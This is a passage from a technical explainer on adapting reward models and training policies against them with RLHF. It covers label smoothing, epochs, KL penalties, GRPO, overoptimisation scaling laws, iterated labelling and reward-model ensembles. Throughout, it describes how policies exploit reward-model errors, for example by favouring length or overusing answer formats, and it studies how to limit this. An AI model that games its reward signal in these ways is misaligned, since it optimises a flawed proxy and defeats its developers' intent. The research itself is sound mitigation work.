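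Label smoothing applies the same correction however many comparisons a pair has. A correction whose effect shrinks as comparisons accumulate can put A first. For example, adding five imaginary wins and five imaginary losses to each pair would leave A with a lead of 0.37 over B and cut C's lead to 0.18. Iterative data smoothing has a similar effect when β is well chosen.

Smoothing still helps in practice. Wang's team trained the 3-billion-parameter GRAM with and without it. Smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the training collection, and from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench. A more conventional form of smoothing raised both by less than a point. The Unified-Feedback test has only 1,000 comparisons, so these gains are more suggestive than conclusive.

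The best amount of smoothing seems to depend on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter model on Unified-Feedback, the paper is inconsistent, describing accuracy as rising until ε reaches 0.1 but placing the peak, 71.9%, at around 0.01. The main results favour the smaller value, since the model trained with ε at 0.1 scored 70.4%. On RewardBench, which is less like the training data, 0.1 was clearly best, at 85.1%. Larger values reduced accuracy on both tests.

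If the pattern is real, a developer who tunes ε only on her own held-out comparisons will probably choose too little smoothing for the unfamiliar responses her policy will produce. She could also tune it on comparisons from a second source.

### One epoch or several

For years, the usual advice was to train a reward model for one epoch. The InstructGPT team found that training its 6-billion-parameter reward model for more than one epoch quickly overfitted the training data and made the validation loss obviously worse. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

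That team even saw overfitting within a single epoch. Its labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, with each response appearing in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, training updated the model on the same response many times in one pass. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update fixed this and gave much better validation loss and accuracy. Developers who collect rankings can do the same.

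Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models that memorised so much that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The company therefore trained them in two stages on different data. The first stage was one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which a group of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality comparisons, with a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high and batches of 16 comparisons instead of 1,024.

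Cohere also gave comparisons different soft labels in the second stage, some of which reflected how strongly people preferred the winner. The most trusted comparisons got a label of 0.999, which corresponds to a margin of 6.9, and trusted ties got 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of zero. Varying the labels allows large margins where the evidence is good and small ones elsewhere, which a single value of ε cannot do.

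Cohere trained first on broad, cheap data and then on a smaller, better set, an order that resembles adaptation. But 350,000 comparisons is a hundred times as many as most developers adapting a reward model will have, and Cohere does not report the effect of a second pass over the better set.

Other teams have trained for longer without this problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets of roughly 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons. They trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. For a separate analysis they continued to five epochs, and accuracy still did not fall significantly.

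*RewardBench 2* trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs. It picked the model with the best benchmark score for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of those 18 had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also produced good policies. A second epoch can therefore be harmless, but the selected models don't show how often it helped.

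GRAM's adaptation runs are the closest to a developer's situation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model for two epochs on each of their small task sets. With a few thousand summary comparisons, it performed nearly as well as when trained on the full dataset. They do not report results for one or three epochs, so two may not be the best number.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. The InstructGPT team saw its validation loss rise, while Singhal's team and *RewardBench 2* judged their models by accuracy. Growing margins can increase the loss without changing accuracy. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time. The correct margin between their rewards is then 0.41, which gives an average loss of 0.67 on new comparisons of this pair. If the margin grows to 5, the average loss triples to 2.0, but the model still ranks A above B, so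 its accuracy stays at 60%.

Overly large margins cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy can fall as well. In Zhu's experiments with HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward models lost significant accuracy as training continued, and Cohere's "collapse" also suggests a problem beyond the margins.

The amount of training in an epoch also depends on the dataset and batch sizes. InstructGPT's reward model trained on 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, or about 500 updates per epoch. GRAM's other reward models trained in batches of 256 comparisons. At that batch size, an epoch on 1,000 comparisons is only four updates, so one pass may leave the model almost unchanged and a second adds very little training. Learning rates matter too because they scale each update, and *RewardBench 2* alone tried rates that differed by a factor of 20.

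The models also differed in how easily they could memorise. Singhal's team appears to have trained its reward models with low-rank updates. Most margins on the training comparisons stayed near zero from the second epoch to the fifth. These models had not memorised the labels, so it is less surprising that longer training did little harm.

Their steady accuracy is only partly reassuring, because the models may have learned to favour longer responses. In the few comparisons with large margins, the longer response mostly won, and when a model was confidently wrong, it was usually because the shorter response had won. On the dataset of answers to general questions, always choosing the longer answer was right 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model was right only 61.5% of the time. A model can learn a rule like this without memorising any comparisons, and held-out accuracy will not reveal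 it if the held-out pairs favour length in the same way.

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to the training data. Removing pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one reduced accuracy on the general questions to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding 25% more pairs worked better. In each added pair, the preferred response was a rejected answer to the prompt, and the other was a good answer to a different prompt. These pairs need no labeller, because an answer to the wrong question is almost always worse. Accuracy held steady or rose by up to 2.6 points across the three datasets, and the correlation between score and length on the general questions fell from 0.72 to 0.35.

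None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of epochs at different dataset sizes, so a developer has to choose that number using her own validation set. She can save several checkpoints during each epoch and compare their loss as well as their accuracy. Accuracy on a few hundred pairs is too imprecise to distinguish most consecutive checkpoints. The loss also depends on the size of each margin, so it can reveal overconfidence sooner.

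If the loss rises while accuracy holds, she can go back to an earlier version or divide all the scores by a constant chosen on the validation set. Dividing shrinks every margin but keeps the responses in the same order, so it doesn't help with a response like C, which is ranked in the wrong place.

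## Training a policy against the adapted reward model

Errors in the adapted reward model matter more once the developer starts training the policy against it, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, including ones the reward model overrates.

### The objective and the policy that maximises it

If training only maximised the expected score, the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

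maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

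Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks that Ziegler and colleagues ran, the labellers judged only style, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

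π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, substitute it back into the objective. For one prompt and any policy π,

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π*.

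The best policy, which reinforcement learning only approximates, is thus a reweighted version of the reference policy. It still sometimes gives lower-scoring responses, but never one that the reference policy could not give.

### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train the policy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes it as PPO without the critic, a second network that predicts the policy's expected score. Instead, GRPO compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

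Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and the adapted reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response is than the policy's usual standard:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the first response more likely and the last two less likely.

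GRPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. For each response, it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that wrote it. If the limit is 20%, raising a good response's probability by more than 20% earns no further credit, and neither does lowering a bad one's by more than 20%. GRPO subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term, whereas PPO implementations often subtract β log(π / π_ref) from each score before computing advantages. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

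A full run takes many such steps. Ziegler's team trained each policy on 2 million responses. For the simple style task, which used about 5,000 human choices, the reward model scored about 400 responses for every choice it was trained on.

### How adaptation changes the score scale

In the formula for the best policy, the score r appears only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

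When β is 0.5 and the reference policy gives two responses equally often, a reward difference of 1 makes the best policy give the better one e² (about 7.4) times as often as the other, or 88% of the times it gives either. A difference of 2 raises the factor to e⁴ (about 55) and the share to 98%.

Adaptation can easily inflate margins, because overfitting widens them even when preference accuracy doesn't change. A developer who tuned β with the general reward model and then switches to the adapted one may apply a much weaker penalty than she intended. She should watch the KL divergence, which would rise faster than before.

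Rescaling the scores fixes the simplest version of this problem. Ziegler's team shifted and scaled each reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses to the task's prompts. Two reward models that differ only by a constant factor then train the same policy at the same β. GRPO has a similar effect because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

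Ziegler's team had a second method, which sets a target for the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of fixing β. After each batch, β rises by up to 2% if the divergence is above the target and falls by up to 2% if it is below. If the reward model's scores double, β should settle at about twice its former value and the policy should end up much the same.

Neither method changes the relative sizes of the margins. Suppose overfitting has given one unusual response a margin of 8 over the alternatives, while ordinary good responses lead bad ones by 1. Dividing every score by 4 reduces these margins to 2 and 0.25. The unusual response's margin is still eight times as large, and the useful differences are now only 0.25. Rescaling also can't correct a wrong ordering.

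Another problem is that the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain each prompt's average score, so those averages may vary arbitrarily. If the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3, and responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. Dividing by 3.2 shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt, which the policy should learn from, to less than a third of their size. GRPO avoids this by subtracting each prompt's mean.

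But GRPO discards the size of the margin. With only two responses to a prompt, their advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the margin is 0.01 or 3. In his textbook, Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose responses have similar scores, and that some researchers propose leaving that step out. Without it, the scale of the reward model's scores would affect the advantages again.

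The responses used to set the scale also matter. In the GRAM experiments, Wang and colleagues standardised each score using the mean and variance of the previous 1,000 scores. If the policy's responses become more alike during training, that variance shrinks, and the same difference in raw score produces a larger difference in reward. With Ziegler's fixed scale, it produces the same difference in reward throughout training.

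### Overoptimisation

Because the best policy's formula contains an exponential, a reward model's error on a rare kind of response can make that kind common. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so it probably has no example of this kind, and the reward model may score it badly wrong. If the reward model scores these responses 5 points above everything else and β is 0.5, their weight relative to other responses grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The best policy then gives this kind of response 69% of the time. With β at 1, it would do so about 1.5% of the time.

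*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this kind of failure develops. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

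They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

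Gao and colleagues give a plausible account of the two constants. Some of the proxy's errors are noise. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score raises the gold reward by half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind makes *a* smaller, but it can't make the gold reward fall. They think the fall happens mostly because the policy reaches responses unlike those in the training data, where the proxy fails in ways that make *b* larger. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the comparisons, but this holds only up to some length.

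For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence has a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy can be derived by ranking every possible response by its score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average log of that factor over the winning responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula is exact when no two responses tie, and otherwise an upper bound.

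Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.8, and best-of-1,000 only 5.9. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that was safe with one method may not be the right limit for the other.

In Gao's experiments, changing the KL penalty coefficient β did not change the gold reward a policy achieved at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. If the result holds for a developer's task, she could save policies throughout training and have people compare outputs from a few of them.

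### How many comparisons the training needs

Proxy reward models trained on more comparisons produced higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold reward, but training for one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially.

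The 2,000 figure probably doesn't apply to adaptation, because a general reward model has already learned to compare responses. Gao's proxy reward models started as language models without that training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, go further and derive a formula for the effect of data. In their model, the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality is at most

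σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the braces are separate limits. K appears because a policy that stays close to the reference can't improve much, even with a perfect reward model. The comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the policy can't do better than the best relevant one. The researchers conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

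To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%, so these results barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. When the labels had no noise, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

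Returns diminish quickly under this rule. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 15%.

The formula may not hold for a developer's own data. The researchers used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts, whereas a developer's might cover a thousand. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting that approximates the best policy, but not reinforcement learning. The theorem also assumes that the M comparisons are the only information about quality. An adapted reward model also draws on its general training, so it may support a larger gain than the formula allows.

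Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods. The curve Gao fitted to reinforcement learning results also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### GRAM's policy-training test

Wang and colleagues tested whether GRAM's better generalisation also reduces overoptimisation. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example answers, then trained it with PPO against several reward models. They measured how often each policy's responses beat GPT-4's, with GPT-4 as the judge.

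| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Scalar model with language-modelling loss | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary generative model | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Generative model with standard label smoothing | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| GRAM | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The team also tracked scores from an oracle reward model trained on preference data that matched the test. For policies trained with the baseline reward models, oracle scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores kept rising. With GRAM, both scores rose. Results were similar for best-of-n sampling, where the baselines' oracle scores fell once the KL divergence passed 3, which corresponds to choosing among about 54 responses.

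GRAM's advantage remains after adjusting for length, so longer answers don't explain it. This is good evidence that a better starting model can train a better policy. But the experiment used the general version of GRAM on general instructions, without adapting it to a task, so it doesn't show whether a few thousand task comparisons would preserve or weaken that advantage. In Marta's robotics experiments, full fine-tuning did ruin some policies.

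### Why the reward model goes stale

Each update moves the policy further from the responses in the developer's comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites a case in which PPO more than doubled the average length of a model's responses. A reward model trained mostly on short answers then had to compare long ones.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the policy's new responses. Ziegler's team collected these labels fastest at the start, and had three-quarters of the labels they planned to add by halfway through training. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new scoring layer and making one pass through all the labels collected so far. A developer adapting a pretrained reward model would instead restart from the general reward model each time, as Hejna and Sadigh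 did in robotics.

The extra labels helped with summaries but not with style, perhaps because style is easy enough to recognise that the reward model stays accurate as the policy changes.

These comparisons don't show whether labels collected late help more than labels collected early. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested this by keeping the total number of labels fixed. In one task, a small language model had to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text. One method collected all 5,600 labels before policy training and then kept the reward model fixed. The other collected 1,600 at the start and 4,000 on the policy's responses during training, updating the reward model as it went. The second method reached a higher true reward, both on this task and on one that rewarded text to which a larger model gave a higher probability than a smaller model did.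 On a third task, which was to use many different nouns, it reached the maximum reward sooner.

Both methods trained the policy with the DPO loss on pairs that the reward model had labelled, so the results may not carry over exactly to PPO. The gold labels in these tasks also came from formulas. Still, the results suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should save some of it for the policy's later responses.

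### Refreshing it without new labels

Sending responses to labellers during training is slow, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model without them.

Lang and colleagues generate new comparisons from the policy's own responses. They train a policy as usual, sample ten responses to each prompt, and group the responses that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, they label its highest-scoring response as better than a random response from another group. They then retrain the reward model on both the human and synthetic comparisons, and train a new policy from the original starting point.

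On 805 test instructions, human judges preferred the resulting policy's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With AI judges and AI training labels, the figures were 50.2% and 46.8%. The 2.3-point gain with human judges is smaller than the margin of error on each figure, which is about 3.4 points.

The method also relies on the policy's most common answer being its best, which is reasonable for a factual question. But if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, its most common answer may well be an exploit, and the synthetic comparisons would reinforce it.

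Krishna and Sahoo reuse old human labels instead in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024). They pause training, select the 2,000 comparisons from a pool of 75,000 that are closest in style to the policy's current responses, and fine-tune the reward model on these before continuing. Similarity to either response in a comparison counts, because a losing response that resembles the policy's output can help the reward model learn what to score low.

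The experiment tested four versions of the filter on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. After two rounds, the policies beat one trained with 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons 53–59% of the time. Against a policy whose reward model had learned from all 75,000 comparisons, two versions won 55% of the time and the other two won only 41%. These results depend heavily on how the filter works and come from only two rounds on a small model.

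This approach suits a developer who has access to the general reward model's training data, because she could search it for comparisons that resemble her policy's new behavior. But if none of the old comparisons include that behavior, filtering them won't produce a label for it.

Wang, Zheng and their colleagues use meta-learning to train the reward model on the original comparisons while keeping it able to tell the policy's new responses apart. They used it to improve a policy over three to four rounds on both HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset. However, a reward model can give two new responses clearly different scores and still rank them in the wrong order, and only new judgements would reveal that.

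### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four full rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model labelled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

After one round, overoptimisation was severe, and the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward no longer collapsed with any way of combining the comparisons, provided the researchers restarted the policy from its original weights. This held even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so at least part of the benefit came from fresher data. Training on all the comparisons from every round worked best.

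The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar from their curve. If a and b stay the same in every round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b × d, while going from three to four adds only 0.29 × b × d.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead kept training the latest policy, damage from early rounds carried over. A better reward model in the next round couldn't repair it, partly because the policy's responses had become too uniform for training to find better ones. So a developer whose policy has exploited the adapted reward model should probably fix the reward model and then retrain from the reference policy.

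The policies in this study had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had only 70 million. Larger reward models overoptimise less, so a developer who uses one may see milder problems.

### Ensembles

Another defence is to train several reward models and be suspicious when they disagree. Suppose five of them score a response 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0. The last has probably made a mistake, but the mean is 1.8, so the policy still gains by exploiting it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score, which here is 0.9. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

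reward = mean − λ × variance

With λ at 0.5, this gives about 0.5, so the response ends up worse than one that all five models score at 1.0.

These rules work only if the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much their mistakes differ. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons.

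The reward models' differences appeared once the researchers used them to select responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run also overrated its choice, while models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower. So fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times produces reward models that share many errors. Using larger models didn't remove the problem.

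Policies trained against an ensemble of five reward models were better than those trained against a single model, and they were better still when the five models differed in pretraining and not only in fine-tuning. But with both kinds of ensemble, policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused certain answer formats.

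This is discouraging for adapting one general model several times with different seeds, the most obvious way to build an ensemble of adapted reward models, because the members would share that model's pretraining and general preference training. The designs reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025) that need less compute have the same weakness. They include one network with several scoring heads and one network with several LoRA updates. An earlier comparison found the LoRA updates more effective than separate heads against reward hacking.

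A developer could get more variety by adapting general reward models from different organisations. She would first have to make their scores comparable, because each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt, and the lowest score might simply come from the model with the lowest constant. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The models may still have learned from some of the same public datasets, and they will all learn from her task comparisons. If her labellers favoured longer answers, every member of the ensemble is likely to favour them too.

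## How well reward accuracy predicts policy quality

A developer who has adapted several reward models, perhaps with different amounts of data or different ways of updating the weights, has to choose one for policy training. The obvious choice is the one with the highest preference accuracy. Checking that choice takes a lot of work, because she would have to train a policy against each reward model and compare the policies. Several research teams have done this, and most report a correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

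### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the same collection of about 105,000 comparisons for all ten, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy.

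The team trained a policy against each reward model and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of improvement = (gold reward after training on the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after training on the gold model − starting gold reward)

If training directly on the gold model raises a policy's gold reward from 0 to 2.0, and training on a proxy raises it from 0 to 1.5, the share of the gain achieved with the proxy is 0.75.

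Reward model accuracy was measured on the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench and their responses, and the policies answered the same prompts. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling (n = 1,280) and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. Accuracy was also less reliable for identifying the best policy than for ranking all of them. The policy from the most accurate reward model had an average reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third) of 0.63 with best-of-n and 0.52 with PPO.

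Random label flips are probably an easy case for predicting policy quality from accuracy. The gold model and the proxies started from the same weights and were trained on the same prompts, so they probably shared most of their systematic biases, such as favoring long answers. A real reward model doesn't share those biases with the people whose judgments it learns to predict.

Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on one-tenth of the data, two-tenths and so on, and tested them with best-of-n sampling. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well than it did among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suspect that the accuracies were too close together. A developer who compares a reward model adapted on 2,000 comparisons with one adapted on 3,000 will often find their accuracies similarly close.

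The main PPO experiments used no KL penalty, unlike most policy training. In a follow-up with the same reward models, the rank correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.50 with β at 0.01, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. A moderate penalty may make the overall ranking more predictable, perhaps because the policy stays closer to familiar responses. But the reciprocal rank for the most accurate reward model's policy fell from 0.52 to 0.38 over the same range. Without a penalty, the correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in the follow-up, so a difference of 0.1 between two correlations could easily be noise.

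### What accuracy would predict if all errors were random

Wen's team also worked out what the relationship should look like in the simplest case, which Gao and colleagues had considered too. The reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, with variances σ_q² for quality and σ² for noise. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Statisticians know it as regression to the mean: a response with a very high score probably had some lucky noise, so its true quality is likely to be lower than its score suggests. On average, the true quality of responses with score c is k × c, where

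k = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ²)

If training raises the policy's average score by 1 point, its true quality should therefore rise by k.

The same two variances determine accuracy. For two random responses, the difference in true quality has variance 2σ_q² and the difference in noise has variance 2σ². The reward model picks the wrong response when the noise difference points the other way and is larger. Wen's team wrote this probability as an integral and solved it numerically, but for normal distributions it simplifies to

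accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√k) / π

or, turned round, k = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

| Accuracy | k, the true gain per point of score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

In this model, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% nearly doubles the true gain from the same increase in score. The formula uses accuracy against perfect labels, however. A reward model that is 71% accurate on a test set with 20% wrong labels has a true accuracy of 85%, as in the earlier example, so its k is 0.79 rather than the 0.38 that 71% would give.

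Random noise alone can't make true quality fall as optimisation continues. When the gold reward was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n sampling drew more responses. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. This fall was overoptimisation, and accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which proxies would lead to it.

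### Moderately accurate reward models

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones. They trained policies to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and the result held in all three tasks. The reward models had trained for 2 to 5,730 steps, and their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

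The experiment is too weak to support a general rule that a developer should stop improving her reward model at some point. The policies were T5 models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the reward models all used one small architecture, Longformer-base. The training set had 3,853 examples from a single dataset. Chen and colleagues list most of these limits.

A bigger problem is that three other reward models, rather than people, scored the finished policies. Their accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, less than 2 points above the best reward models under test. An evaluator that is wrong in about three cases out of ten can easily score a policy higher for the wrong reasons, and when it disagrees with a reward model that is almost as accurate, there is little basis for trusting the evaluator. The team also looked for the best-performing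 policies among many combinations of accuracy and training time, and the highest of many noisy results is partly luck.

Their explanation is that moderately accurate reward models give feedback better suited to the task. But this doesn't predict much, because it has to cover three different patterns of feedback. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best one gave higher and more varied rewards for relevance, higher and less varied rewards for factuality, and lower and more varied rewards for completeness.

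A simpler possibility is that the reward models trained longest had overfitted, which could harm a policy even while accuracy holds steady. The team stopped policy training once the KL divergence passed a threshold, so a policy trained against a reward model with larger margins might also have reached that threshold sooner. The paper does not separate training time from accuracy well enough to test either explanation.

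### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* compared accuracy with results from both ways of using a reward model, on a larger scale. In most categories of its accuracy test, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%.

For best-of-n sampling, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven public benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual recall and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

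This figure is partly a result of using a fairly weak model to write the answers. The researchers had tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that it hardly mattered which one a reward model picked. The relationship is likely to be weaker for a developer whose policy is already good at her task.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1. The table groups the reward models by where they came from. "Tulu data" means a public set of 270,000 comparisons whose prompts the policy also trained on, and "Skywork data" means another public set of 80,000.

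| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu models, trained on Tulu data, with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From Tulu models, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From a Tulu model, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

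Within the first group, reward model accuracy had no visible effect on PPO results. A policy trained against a reward model that scored 49.8 scored 60.2, and one trained against a reward model that scored 68.7 scored 59.8. The reward models from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap.

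The researchers attribute this to the models' lineage. The policy and the Llama reward models all started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but were then trained differently, so even a reward model from the same broad family can be a poor match for the policy. One possible reason is that reward models slightly favour the style of the model they started from. The researchers confirmed this preference by having reward models rank answers from eight language models.

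The 17 results also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models a study includes. The correlation between the published RewardBench 2 and PPO scores is 0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three reward models with flipped labels. The benchmark easily separates broken reward models from working ones, but it was a poor guide for choosing between the working ones in this sample, where higher scores belonged mostly to reward models that suited the policy less well.

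The design may hide real differences in the first group, because the researchers reported the best intermediate version of each policy across several training settings. If a less accurate reward model leads to a policy that peaks early and then gets worse, the reported result won't show the decline.

### Testing on the prompts that matter

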